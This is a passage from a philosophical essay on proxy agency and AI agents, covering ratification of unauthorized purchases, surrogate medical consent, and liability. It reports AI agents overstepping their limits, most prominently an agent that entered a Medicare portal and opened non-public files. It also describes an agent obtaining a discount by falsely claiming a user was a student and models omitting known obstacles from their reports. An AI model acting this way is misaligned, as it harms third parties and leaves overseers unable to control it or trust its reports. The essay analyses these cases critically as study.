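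The House of Lords held that the firm was not liable. Roberts had not professed to act for anyone else, so the firm could not adopt what he did. Lord Macnaghten said that obligations should not be founded on "undisclosed intentions".

This result is odd because English law recognizes undisclosed principals, whom the third party does not know exist. If Roberts had kept to his limit, Durant could have sued the firm even though he had never heard of it when he made the sale. It is not obvious why an authorization Durant knew nothing about should bind the firm when its approval the next day does not.

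One answer is that an authorization already exists when the contract is made, and a letter may prove it. If Roberts had no authority and did not say he was buying for anyone else, only his private purpose connected the firm to the sale, and he could have invented that purpose later. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a stranger who claims the benefit of someone else's bargain, but a weaker reason to let the Keighley firm off, since the firm had itself agreed to take the wheat.

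The *Restatement* is more favorable to people in Durant's position. It allows a person to ratify an act if the actor either purported to be his agent or was in fact acting as his agent, so an undisclosed principal can ratify too.

### Whether adoption changes the past

Suppose Operator orders the eggs on Monday and Fowler adopts the purchase on Wednesday. On Tuesday a friend says, "Fowler hasn't bought any eggs." If adoption makes the purchase Fowler's act as of Monday, the friend was wrong, though nothing she could have found out on Tuesday would have shown it.

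Later events often let us describe earlier ones in new ways. Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) points out that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun. Historians could describe 1618 that way once the war had ended, but its ending did not change what happened that year. Similarly, from Wednesday on we can truly describe Monday's order as one that Fowler later adopted, without changing what happened on Monday. The claim that he was buying eggs on Monday, when he had only asked about them, goes further.

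On Garcia-Godinez's account, a proxy action has two parts, an authorization and an execution, and the proxy acts because of the authorization. The authorization therefore can't follow the execution, since Operator can't have bought the eggs on Monday because of something Fowler did on Wednesday.

The legal rules make more sense if adoption changes only what people can claim from one another now. Suppose a company's clerk sells its van to Anna on Monday without authority. On Tuesday the company sells the same van to Ben, and on Wednesday it tries to adopt Monday's sale. If adoption changed the past, the company would have had no van to sell on Tuesday, and Ben would lose it. The *Restatement* protects people like Ben, who acquired an interest before the adoption. It also says that ratification creates the effects of authority retroactively, not that the authority existed all along.

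A backdated pay rise works in much the same way. If an employer announces in June that a rise applies from January, the employee is now owed the difference as if her pay had gone up in January, though it hadn't. So Fowler's friend was right on Tuesday, even though on Wednesday Fowler took on the purchase as if he had authorized it on Monday.

### Adopting a purchase and excusing a wrong

Fowler can keep the eggs and still complain to OpenAI. By adopting the purchase, he accepts that he owes Instacart the money, without having to accept that Operator was right to spend it. Similarly, under the *Restatement*, a human agent cannot use ratification as a defence against a principal who ratified only to avoid a loss. Someone who can't return a dozen eggs and eats them to avoid wasting them is in that position.

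Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who used AI tools to run his company. The software sometimes quoted customers the wrong price. He honoured those prices but kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes. If the quotes did not already bind him, he adopted them without approving of how they came about.

It is also possible to excuse an act without adopting it. Fowler could send the eggs back and tell OpenAI not to worry.

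Adoption can even make a person answerable for a wrong. Suppose a gardener climbs into a neighbour's garden and cuts down a pear tree because it shades his client's roses. The client did not ask for this, but she is delighted and says that she will stand by it. She has now taken on his trespass and may have to pay the neighbour. Her approval does not make the trespass permissible, because she had no right to let anyone into that garden. (Whether she must answer for harm that she refuses to adopt is a separate question.)

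The neighbour did have that right. Suppose he comes home and says, "I never liked that tree. You were welcome to it." Has the gardener now done nothing wrong?

The neighbour has given up his complaint, and probably any claim to compensation. But permission is supposed to settle what someone may do before he does it. The gardener had no permission when he reached the fence, and hoping to get it later couldn't make the entry permissible. If it could, a trespasser who was good at winning people over afterwards would hardly ever have done wrong.

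Some philosophers give later consent a larger role. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter argued that it can justify interfering with people for their own good. The idea is attractive when someone drags a drunk friend away from a fight and the friend thanks him the next morning, though the danger and what the friend would have wanted if sober seem to have justified the rescue that night. The thanks are evidence of this, but the rescue would have been just as permissible if the friend had died before he could thank anyone.

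In a harder case, nineteenth-century English courts allowed a landlord to adopt an unauthorized seizure of his tenant's goods for unpaid rent, which made the seizure lawful. Later approval does seem to cure a trespass here, but the landlord had the right to seize the goods from the start, and the bailiff lacked only his authorization. The tenant lost his claim once the landlord gave it, though the bailiff had still taken the goods without knowing whether anyone would back him.

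### Whether software professes to act for anyone

Ratification means adopting someone else's act, so if Operator is only an instrument, as the *Restatement*'s comment on computer programs implies, it would be more natural to say that Fowler made a new purchase on Wednesday by keeping the eggs at the price charged. He would still owe $31.43. But the difference would matter in a case like Lambert's, because a new agreement cannot take effect from a date before the withdrawal.

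If we do treat the AI agent as acting for someone, the English requirement that it profess to do so is fairly easy to apply. The decision in *Keighley* depended on what Roberts let Durant know, not on his private purpose. An agent that writes to a hotel, "I am booking on behalf of Maria Lopez", has professed to act for her whether or not it has intentions.

Operator, however, used Fowler's own account, so Instacart would have seen no sign that anyone was acting for him. In *Brook v. Hook* (1871), an English court refused to let a man ratify a promissory note on which someone had forged his signature, partly because a forger pretends to be another person rather than claiming to represent him. Operator had no plan to deceive anyone, but its order looked the same as one Fowler had placed himself. On a strict reading of the English cases, Fowler might have nothing to ratify.

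That seems too strict for online shopping, where the name on an account mainly shows who will pay. American law is more flexible even about forgery. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted, lets people ratify unauthorized signatures on cheques and notes.

If the AI agent instead buys through an account in its developer's name and the shop never hears of Fowler, he is an undisclosed principal, and *Keighley* would stop him from ratifying the purchase. Under the *Restatement* he could ratify it if the agent was in fact acting for him. The developer's records would show whose task the agent was working on, and they might be better evidence than Durant could have had of what Roberts was thinking. We could therefore find out whom the agent was acting for without settling whether software has a mind.

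### Knowing what the agent did

Now suppose Maria asked the agent only to compare hotels for a conference, but it booked one. The agent took 400 steps, and its two-line summary gives her the hotel's name and the price, €640. She replies "Great". The summary doesn't mention that the booking is non-refundable or that the agent got a discount by claiming she was a student.

Maria needs to know whom she is dealing with, what she owes, what terms apply and what the agent said to get them, but she does not need to know about every click. The refund terms and the false claim are both material, so under the *Restatement*'s rule her "Great" does not bind her if she did not know that anything was missing.

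The same rule treats her differently if she knows she doesn't have the full story and goes ahead anyway. If the agent offers her the complete record and she answers, "I don't care how you did it, I'll take the room", she accepts the risk of whatever the record contains. That is fair when the surprise is a cancellation fee. It is less fair if every user can open a 400-step record that nobody could be expected to read. So a link to a long record should not be enough to show that she knowingly took the risk.

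A principal has to answer for what her agent knows because the agent is acting for her with authority. Whether Maria has accepted this booking as an act done for her is in dispute, and we can't settle that by counting the agent's knowledge of the refund terms as hers.

So Maria depends on the summary, which comes from the same system that overstepped its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra has not removed the worry. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Maria may need to know about such an obstacle, since an agent that found no refundable rooms may have booked a non-refundable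 one.

### Failing to undo

If Maria reads an accurate summary and does nothing, whether she has adopted the booking depends on what she could have done. If she knows she can cancel free of charge until Friday and lets Friday pass, the hotel can reasonably take her silence as acceptance. Her silence isn't evidence of acceptance if she hasn't read the summary.

Keeping a benefit does not always amount to adoption either. In *Forman v. The Liddesdale* (1900), a firm repaired a stranded ship and did work that the owner had not authorized. The owner took the ship back and sold it, and the firm argued that he had accepted the extra work by doing so. The Privy Council disagreed, because the ship was his and he could not take it back without the repairs.

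Many unauthorized acts by AI agents resemble those repairs. If an agent that was asked to find a bug also rewrites half of a company's software, the company can hardly stop using its own product while it decides whether to approve. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain themselves in ways that help users see when and how to reverse what the agents did. A user's silence would then mean more, because a user who knew they could easily undo something has less excuse for leaving it in place. But some acts, such as sending an email, can't be undone even if the agent explains them well.

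Repeated silence can also authorize future acts. Suppose Operator keeps ordering eggs every Monday, and Fowler eats them each time without complaint. A human assistant would by then have good reason to think he wanted eggs on Mondays, and would have actual authority to buy them. If Operator keeps a record of past orders and draws the same conclusion from it, Fowler can hardly object in the tenth week that nobody told it to buy eggs.

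## A surrogate consents to treatment: handing over the power to consent, waive and permit

Geoffrey Fowler could decide afterwards whether to keep the eggs, but a patient who can no longer communicate may never get to approve or reject what others decided for her.

Suppose Ruth, a 71-year-old retired translator, has a severe stroke. She can't swallow or speak, and her doctors want to put a feeding tube into her stomach. She left no instructions and appointed nobody to decide for her, so the doctors ask her daughter Clara, who signs the consent form. The hospital is also considering software that would learn from Ruth's letters and emails and predict what she would choose.

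Clara's signature removes the surgeon's duty not to cut into Ruth. The philosopher Joseph Raz called the ability to make such a change a normative power. According to his *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), an act that changes people's rights and duties is an exercise of a normative power only if it has this effect because it is desirable for people to be able to make such changes when they want to. Consent meets this condition, since it has its effect so that people can decide what others may do to them. Moving to another town may change the taxes someone owes, but it is not an exercise of a normative power, because the town does not tax its residents so that they can choose their taxes by moving.

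### Predicting consent and giving it

If I take my neighbour's bicycle without asking, I take it without her permission, even if I know she would have lent it to me. The same holds in medicine. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient in Minnesota had agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. He operated skilfully, and her family doctor was present and did not object, but the court held that operating without her consent was a battery.

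Showing that the patient would have said yes would not have helped the surgeon. Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and the same is true of hypothetical consent. If the hospital's software calculates that Ruth would be 93% likely to accept the tube, Clara can use that as evidence about Ruth. But somebody still has to consent, or the doctors need a different justification.

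They often have one. Doctors treat unconscious accident victims without anyone's consent. In England, a relative has no power to consent for an adult unless the patient or a court has granted it. Doctors consult the family and then treat according to the patient's best interests, so Clara's signature would add nothing there. A good prediction could help justify treating Ruth under such a system, although nobody would have consented.

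### What a surrogate should aim at

Most American states tell doctors to turn to relatives in a fixed order if the patient has not appointed anyone. These surrogates are supposed to follow the substituted-judgement standard, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would decide if she were able to, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate instead chooses the option that would be best for the patient's overall well-being.

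Suppose Ruth once wrote to a friend, after visiting her brother in a nursing home, that she would rather die than live on a feeding tube. Her doctors think she has a fair chance of eating normally within three months. Under substituted judgement, Clara has to work out whether her mother also meant a temporary tube, and refuse it if she did. Under the best-interests standard, Clara might accept the tube because Ruth could live for years afterwards.

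The two standards overlap, because what is good for Ruth depends partly on what she values. English law requires anyone who decides in a patient's best interests to consider her past wishes. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes using predictions of patients' preferences to improve best-interests decisions.

Substituted judgement gives little guidance about someone who has never been able to form a view. In 1977 a Massachusetts court applied it to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent and took his actual incompetence into account. It is hard to see what would make one answer true rather than another.

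*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Dworkin discussed a woman who had asked doctors not to treat her if she developed dementia, but who was content once she had it. He thought her earlier wishes should prevail because they expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser objected that this would let a contented patient die for the sake of values she no longer holds. Better predictions would not resolve this dispute, because both could agree about what the woman used to want.

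### How well relatives predict

The main evidence on how well surrogates predict patients' choices is a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, which they describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The review combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies used 151 hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke. They asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation, and separately asked surrogates to guess the patients' answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, they were correct 79% of the time for scenarios involving the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time for those involving dementia.

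Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' wishes no better than next of kin did, and discussing those wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors predicted less accurately than relatives in several studies. Surrogates may err partly because people assume others are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would.

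Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of mostly easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. So in these scenarios, relatives who knew the patient predicted her wishes no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

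These studies measure guesses about hypothetical cases, and a frightened relative in a real hospital may do worse. They also measure only accuracy, but a surrogate who guesses wrongly has still consented, just as the votes that Rosa's brother got wrong still counted as hers. If accuracy were the only reason for asking relatives, the simple rule would be a serious alternative. Shalowitz and colleagues therefore ask whether patients care more about which decision is made for them or about who makes it.

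### Software trained on the patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a "patient preference predictor", which would use survey data from many people to predict a patient's wishes from facts such as her age and education. Critics objected that this treats her as a typical member of a group and that even a correct prediction takes no account of her own reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, training a language model further on material from the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires and even shopping histories, with more weight on whatever is medically relevant. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how far she would want her family involved. Their example is a 26-year-old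 woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while her own writings suggest that she would accept it.

The software adds little if Ruth wrote clearly about feeding tubes in a letter, because Clara can read it herself. If Ruth never mentioned them, the software has to extrapolate from her opinions about other things, and its answer is much harder to trust. The software would be most useful when the evidence is relevant but scattered over 30 years of correspondence that nobody has time to read before Thursday.

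Starke and colleagues (2025) ran the best test so far in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, though without a language model. They trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That is close to the 68% in the older review, but the comparison with partners is more informative because it concerns the same people and the same question.

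Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested the language model GPT-4o with 15 people aged 40 and over in Singapore. The participants told it their preferences and then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with a divided family. They agreed with its decisions about resuscitation 86.7% of the time. This doesn't show that the model does better than a daughter would, because the participants had just told it what they cared about, and it never had to predict the wishes of someone who could no longer correct it.

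Other researchers have tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients, whose answers they generate from statistical models of real patients. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* puts its accuracy at about 70% for average choices but leaves open whether the model can predict how one patient differs from another, which is what Clara would need it to do. All these language models are old now, and newer ones may well do better.

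In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. They concede that nobody can fully check a prediction of a patient's preferences, since the patient may die or recover with different views, but they point out that this is equally true of a relative's guess.

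Training data could also lead the software to predict a patient's wishes incorrectly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on their records might treat distrust of doctors as a wish for every possible treatment.

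### Two accounts of delegated consent

Suppose now that before her stroke Ruth had signed a document appointing Clara to make medical decisions for her. On the transfer account, this gave Clara the power to consent for her mother. Clara exercises that power when she signs, and the surgeon may operate as if Ruth had signed. ("Transfer" is slightly misleading, because Ruth could still have decided for herself while she was able to. She gave Clara something more like a second key.)

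Saba Bazargan-Forward's *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* (2018) supports the idea that a proxy can act on permissions that seem to belong to one person alone. If a woman and two strangers are drowning, she may save herself rather than the strangers, because people may give their own lives extra weight. Bazargan-Forward argues that she can sometimes vest this permission in a proxy. A friend with a boat could then rescue her first, even though he should otherwise save the two strangers.

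Garcia-Godinez calls this vicarious agency rather than proxy agency, because the friend receives a permission, not a power. He may do something that would otherwise be wrong, but unlike Clara, who releases the surgeon from a duty, he does not release anyone else from one. Garcia-Godinez is right about this, but Bazargan-Forward's argument still helps the transfer account, because if someone else can act on my permission to favour my own life, it is harder to insist that my power to consent must stay with me.

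Garcia-Godinez faces a greater problem. He thinks principals can authorize only what they could do themselves, and Ruth can no longer consent to anything. Similarly, under the common law, an agent's authority normally ended when the principal lost her mental capacity. American states had to pass statutes to create "durable" powers of attorney that survive this loss. Garcia-Godinez could answer that Ruth was able to consent when she appointed Clara. But Ruth can no longer correct or dismiss Clara, so it is less natural to say that Ruth is now acting through her.

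On the conditional account, Ruth herself consented in advance to whatever treatment Clara would choose. Clara's choice only determines which treatment that is, so the account requires no transfer of power. Similarly, two neighbours can agree to buy and sell a strip of land at whatever price a surveyor names. The surveyor sets the price but does not exercise either neighbour's power to make the contract.

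The accounts can lead to different conclusions when the surrogate makes a mistake. Suppose Clara signs the form for the feeding tube, thinking it is for a blood test. On the transfer account, there is no consent to the tube, because she did not intend to permit it. On the conditional account, the answer depends on whether Ruth's condition was Clara's decision or just her signature. Most people would mean the decision, but Ruth could have said otherwise.

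The transfer account better describes what good surrogates do. Clara might agree to the tube for only six weeks, ask for a second opinion, and change her mind when the scans come back. A defender of the conditional account can say that Ruth consented in advance to all of this, but that attributes a very complicated consent to someone who signed a one-page form.

Neither account explains how Clara could consent in the original story, where Ruth appointed nobody. There, Clara's power comes from the law, as does the power of the guardian who sells a child's house.

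The conditional account, however, gives the hospital's software a role that it could not have on the transfer account. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide. If Ruth had chosen the predictor, its output would determine what she had consented to, although the software cannot itself consent to anything. Earp and colleagues report that some of their commentators suggest the software could also draft a patient's instructions while she is still well, so that she can correct and approve them. The instructions would then be her own decision rather than a prediction of it.

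### An AI agent accepts a privacy notice

Nadia is tired of privacy notices and tells her AI agent, "Allow what a service needs and refuse the rest." A running app asks for her location to map her route, and the agent clicks "Accept". Later, the app asks to share her location history with "partners who help us improve the service". The agent accepts again, and one of those partners sells data to insurers.

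On the transfer account, the agent has to exercise Nadia's power to permit these uses. Raz's explanation of such powers assumes people who can use them deliberately, so the account seems to require a proxy that can intend to change her rights. A program that clicks whichever button closes the notice fastest has no such intention. One that compares each request with Nadia's instruction comes closer, but it raises the same doubts about intention as the AI agent that sold Irene's house. If the agent lacks the required intention, its clicks don't give the app permission.

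The conditional account needs only Nadia's instruction and a way to tell whether a request meets it. It works well for the map, since she would hardly be surprised that a map needs her location, but badly for the insurers, whom she never thought about. In their case, the agent relied on the app's vague wording to decide what the service "needs".

We can't require Nadia to foresee every outcome, or nobody could consent in advance to anything complicated. A patient in an English hospital signs a form saying that surgeons will add procedures only if they are necessary to save her life or prevent serious harm. She can't know which procedures might be added, but she knows what kind of reason would justify them. Nadia's instruction gives her that sort of control over the map but not over the partners, so the agent should have asked her about the partners.

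European data protection law similarly requires consent to be "specific" and "informed". In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a box the website had already ticked does not count as consent. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu also argues that users do not authorize an AI agent merely by using it or by accepting a platform's general terms. They must be able to decide which activities to hand over, and to take them back. By this test, Nadia's rule would count as authorization, but a factory setting that accepts every notice would not.

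Letting software refuse on Nadia's behalf is easier to justify than letting it accept, because after a mistaken refusal she still has a right she can give up later, whereas she may never get her data back if the agent accepts by mistake. California already requires many businesses to respect a browser signal telling them not to sell a visitor's data.

### Powers that people are supposed to exercise themselves

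Voting is the least convincing example on the usual list of things nobody can do for someone else, which also includes marrying, forgiving and consenting to sex. Shareholders routinely vote by proxy, and British voters who will be away on polling day can appoint someone to vote for them. The main objection to proxies in public elections is that they make it easier to buy or coerce votes. British law therefore lets one proxy vote for at most four people, no more than two of whom may live in the country.

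People can also marry by proxy. In 1810 Napoleon married Marie Louise of Austria in Vienna while he was in France, with her uncle standing in for him. Montana still allows a wedding with both partners absent if one of them lives in the state or is serving in the armed forces. Catholic canon law also permits a proxy, but only with a mandate to marry a particular person. If the absent partner withdraws the mandate before the ceremony, there is no marriage, even if nobody present knows about the withdrawal.

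So the proxy may say the words but not choose the spouse. In German legal terms, he is closer to a messenger than to a representative. American criminal law similarly reserves some decisions for the defendant. A lawyer can decide which arguments to make, but only the defendant can decide to plead guilty or give up a jury trial. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), a lawyer hoping to save his client from a death sentence told the jury that the client had killed three people. The client insisted that he was innocent, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

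A person can also send her forgiveness through a messenger ("Tell him I forgive him"), but nobody else can decide to forgive for her. In *The Sunflower*, Simon Wiesenthal describes how a dying SS man asked him, as a Jewish prisoner, to forgive crimes against other Jews. Wiesenthal left the room without answering. One reason he could not forgive for the victims is that forgiving usually involves giving up resentment, and nobody can give up another person's resentment. A bank clerk can "forgive" a customer's loan for the bank because that changes only what the customer owes.

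Sexual consent is the strictest case, because even the person's own earlier consent may not be enough. In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people cannot consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious. Surgical patients, by contrast, do consent in advance to what happens while they are unconscious. The conditional account therefore fails for sex even when no proxy is involved.

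Raz's definition suggests why the powers differ. If a power exists because it is valuable for people to be able to make a certain change, we can ask whether that value remains when someone else makes the change for them. An owner who sells her house through an agent still gets the benefit of the power to sell. Sexual consent protects a person's control over her body from moment to moment, and a proxy's consent would take that control away. In marriage, it matters most that each partner chooses the other, so someone else can say the vows for them.

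An AI agent that conveyed a decision of this kind would raise few new problems. If a state allowed a program to say a soldier's vows to the woman he had named, he would still have chosen her himself. Voting is different, because one company's software could act for a million voters, and a limit of four voters per proxy would not prevent this if each copy of the program counted as a separate proxy. That is a reason to forbid software proxies for a power even where we allow human ones.

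Medical consent may belong on the longer list for some patients and not for others. If Ruth would have wanted Clara to decide because Clara is her daughter, more accurate software would not give Ruth what she wanted. But 6 of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For such a patient, the decision may fall to a public guardian who has never met her. A program she trained herself might then be the only substantial source of information about what she wanted.

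## An OpenAI agent opens government files: why anyone should answer for what a proxy does

Nadia at least had the right to share the data her agent gave away. In June 2026, an AI agent opened files that neither it nor the company running it had any right to see, and the company later had to explain itself to a foreign parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent was supposed to find publicly available statistics. When it couldn't get the data it was looking for, it entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

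Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails the government released in November. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

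Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that it did not release the findings. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report such incidents.

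Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* describes the agent as a model in an internal training and evaluation environment. OpenAI had therefore built and deployed the agent, and OpenAI rather than a customer had instructed it. If the agent had a principal, it was OpenAI. But Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". Even if that is true, OpenAI may still have to answer for what the agent did.

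### Why one party should answer for another

Joel Feinberg, who doubted that a master acts when his servant does, gave a classic account of vicarious liability in *Collective Responsibility* (1968). Ordinarily, someone is liable for a harm if he contributed to it, he was at fault, and the faulty part of his conduct helped cause it. Feinberg thought liability could pass from the person at fault to someone else, but guilt could not. A mother can pay her son's speeding fine, but that doesn't make her guilty of speeding.

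*Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* (Daniela Glavaničová and Matteo Pascucci, 2024) separates defining vicarious responsibility from justifying it. A statute can define who has to pay for whose actions, but the person who pays can still ask why.

As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI authorized only the research, not the intrusion. Courts have still held employers liable in similar circumstances. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his bus across the road to block a rival company's bus, although his employer had told him in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he was doing the job it employed him to do, even though he did it in a forbidden way. The Medicare agent was likewise looking for the statistics OpenAI had asked for. If a principal can be liable for an act it expressly forbade, its liability can't depend on having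 authorized that act.

Another possible reason is control. OpenAI chose the model and the task, and according to Information Age it ran the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. It could also have watched the agent more closely. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. This monitoring allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

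Nobody at OpenAI was steering the agent when it entered the portal. If only actual control counted, a developer could escape responsibility by supervising its agents less. We should therefore ask what control the company could reasonably have had. But being able to prevent something isn't enough to make someone answerable for it. Services Australia could have prevented the intrusion with a more secure portal, and Kwon suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but Services Australia is no more answerable for the intrusion than a householder who leaves a window open is for a burglary.

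Responsibility for what a proxy does doesn't seem to come from benefiting from it, although an old legal maxim holds that whoever takes the benefit of something should also bear its burdens. Under the maxim, a bus company should pay for accidents because it keeps the fares. OpenAI trains and tests agents to sell better ones, so it stood to gain from this kind of exercise, though probably not from the files themselves. But its customers also benefit from better models, and we wouldn't make them pay for the Medicare investigation. A charity that sends out a volunteer driver makes no profit, yet it may still owe something to a pedestrian he hits. Garcia-Godinez also denies that proxy responsibility comes from benefit, and bases it on the parties' deliberate acceptance of the risks of acting together.

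OpenAI also created a risk for other people, including Services Australia, which had no say in whether OpenAI should run the experiment. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through into a neighbour's mine. He had to pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. A capable agent with internet access and fewer safeguards than usual is dangerous in a similar way.

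OpenAI could reply that nobody had reason to expect this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* calls the hack the first of its kind reported in the world. That novelty is a good reason to blame the company less, but a weaker reason to leave the victim with the costs, because a developer that can't predict what its agent will do at least knows that the agent is unpredictable.

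Creating the risk therefore seems the strongest of these reasons, especially when the developer could have controlled the agent better. That reason would be harder to apply if a customer had given the agent its task, because both the customer and the developer would have created the risk. In *Vicarious Liability* (2022), Glavaničová and Pascucci propose making manufacturers vicariously liable when an AI system with a design defect causes harm. This would help a victim who cannot show that anyone at the company was careless, but someone would still have to decide whether an agent that ignores a website's restrictions is defective or just good at finding information.

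### Being bound up with what happened

People sometimes take responsibility for things that happened even though they did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did.

Trystan Goetze extends this idea to what other people and machines do. In *Moral Entanglement* (2021), Goetze distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility: accepting fault, taking on obligations, and carrying out obligations one already has. Which is appropriate depends on how far a person's identity and activities are bound up with what happened, which Goetze calls moral entanglement. Parents, for example, are more entangled with what their small child does than an uncle is. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze applies the idea to computing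 professionals, arguing that they should take responsibility for the systems they build even when those systems behave in ways their builders could not predict.

OpenAI did all three to some extent. It accepted fault for its slow response, promised to notify people immediately, and began to keep that promise by alerting New South Wales. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), it also said it would set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

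Moral entanglement explains why an apology from OpenAI was more fitting than one from, say, Microsoft, but it is less useful for deciding who has to pay. OpenAI is entangled with the result, whatever it calls the agent, because the agent was doing a task OpenAI gave it in a setting OpenAI had chosen. A company can still distance itself from its agent by talking about it as if it were a stranger. The Australian government made this easier by calling the program "a rogue AI agent", which suggests an employee who has gone off on his own.

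An engineer at OpenAI who worked only on speech recognition might feel ashamed of the Medicare incident. On Goetze's account, her shame makes sense because the incident involved her company and her profession. But it would be wrong to ask her to compensate anyone. Entanglement may therefore help us decide who should apologize, but we should decide who bears the costs by looking at control and risk.

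### Explaining and repairing without blame

Holding a company responsible for its agent may still seem unfair if the company did everything it could to prevent the harm. Suppose OpenAI had used every precaution known in June 2026. On Feinberg's view, fault would not pass from the agent to OpenAI. The agent probably can't be at fault either, so nobody would deserve blame for the intrusion.

OpenAI could still owe Services Australia an explanation and some help putting things right. A guest who faints and knocks over a vase isn't to blame, but if he is decent, he explains what happened and asks what he can do about it.

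The duty to explain falls on OpenAI partly because it has the records. If Kwon is right that the breach might otherwise have gone unnoticed, only the company could have started the investigation. The duty also has to cover corrections. OpenAI's security team wrote in the email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Edison's later account of what OpenAI confirmed includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. First reports will sometimes be wrong, but the company should then update them, and waiting a month for a complete account has drawbacks too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon's conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

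OpenAI's handling of its report in the month between August and September was the company's own mistake, even if the intrusion wasn't. People at OpenAI knew about the incident and chose when and how to report it, so we can criticize them without a theory of vicarious responsibility. According to KBC, Kwon explained that they had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff.

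Keeping blame separate also makes explanations easier to get. If every report counted as a confession, companies would wait for their lawyers to finish reviewing the incident before telling anyone. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time under the Australian scheme can expect some protection from penalties.

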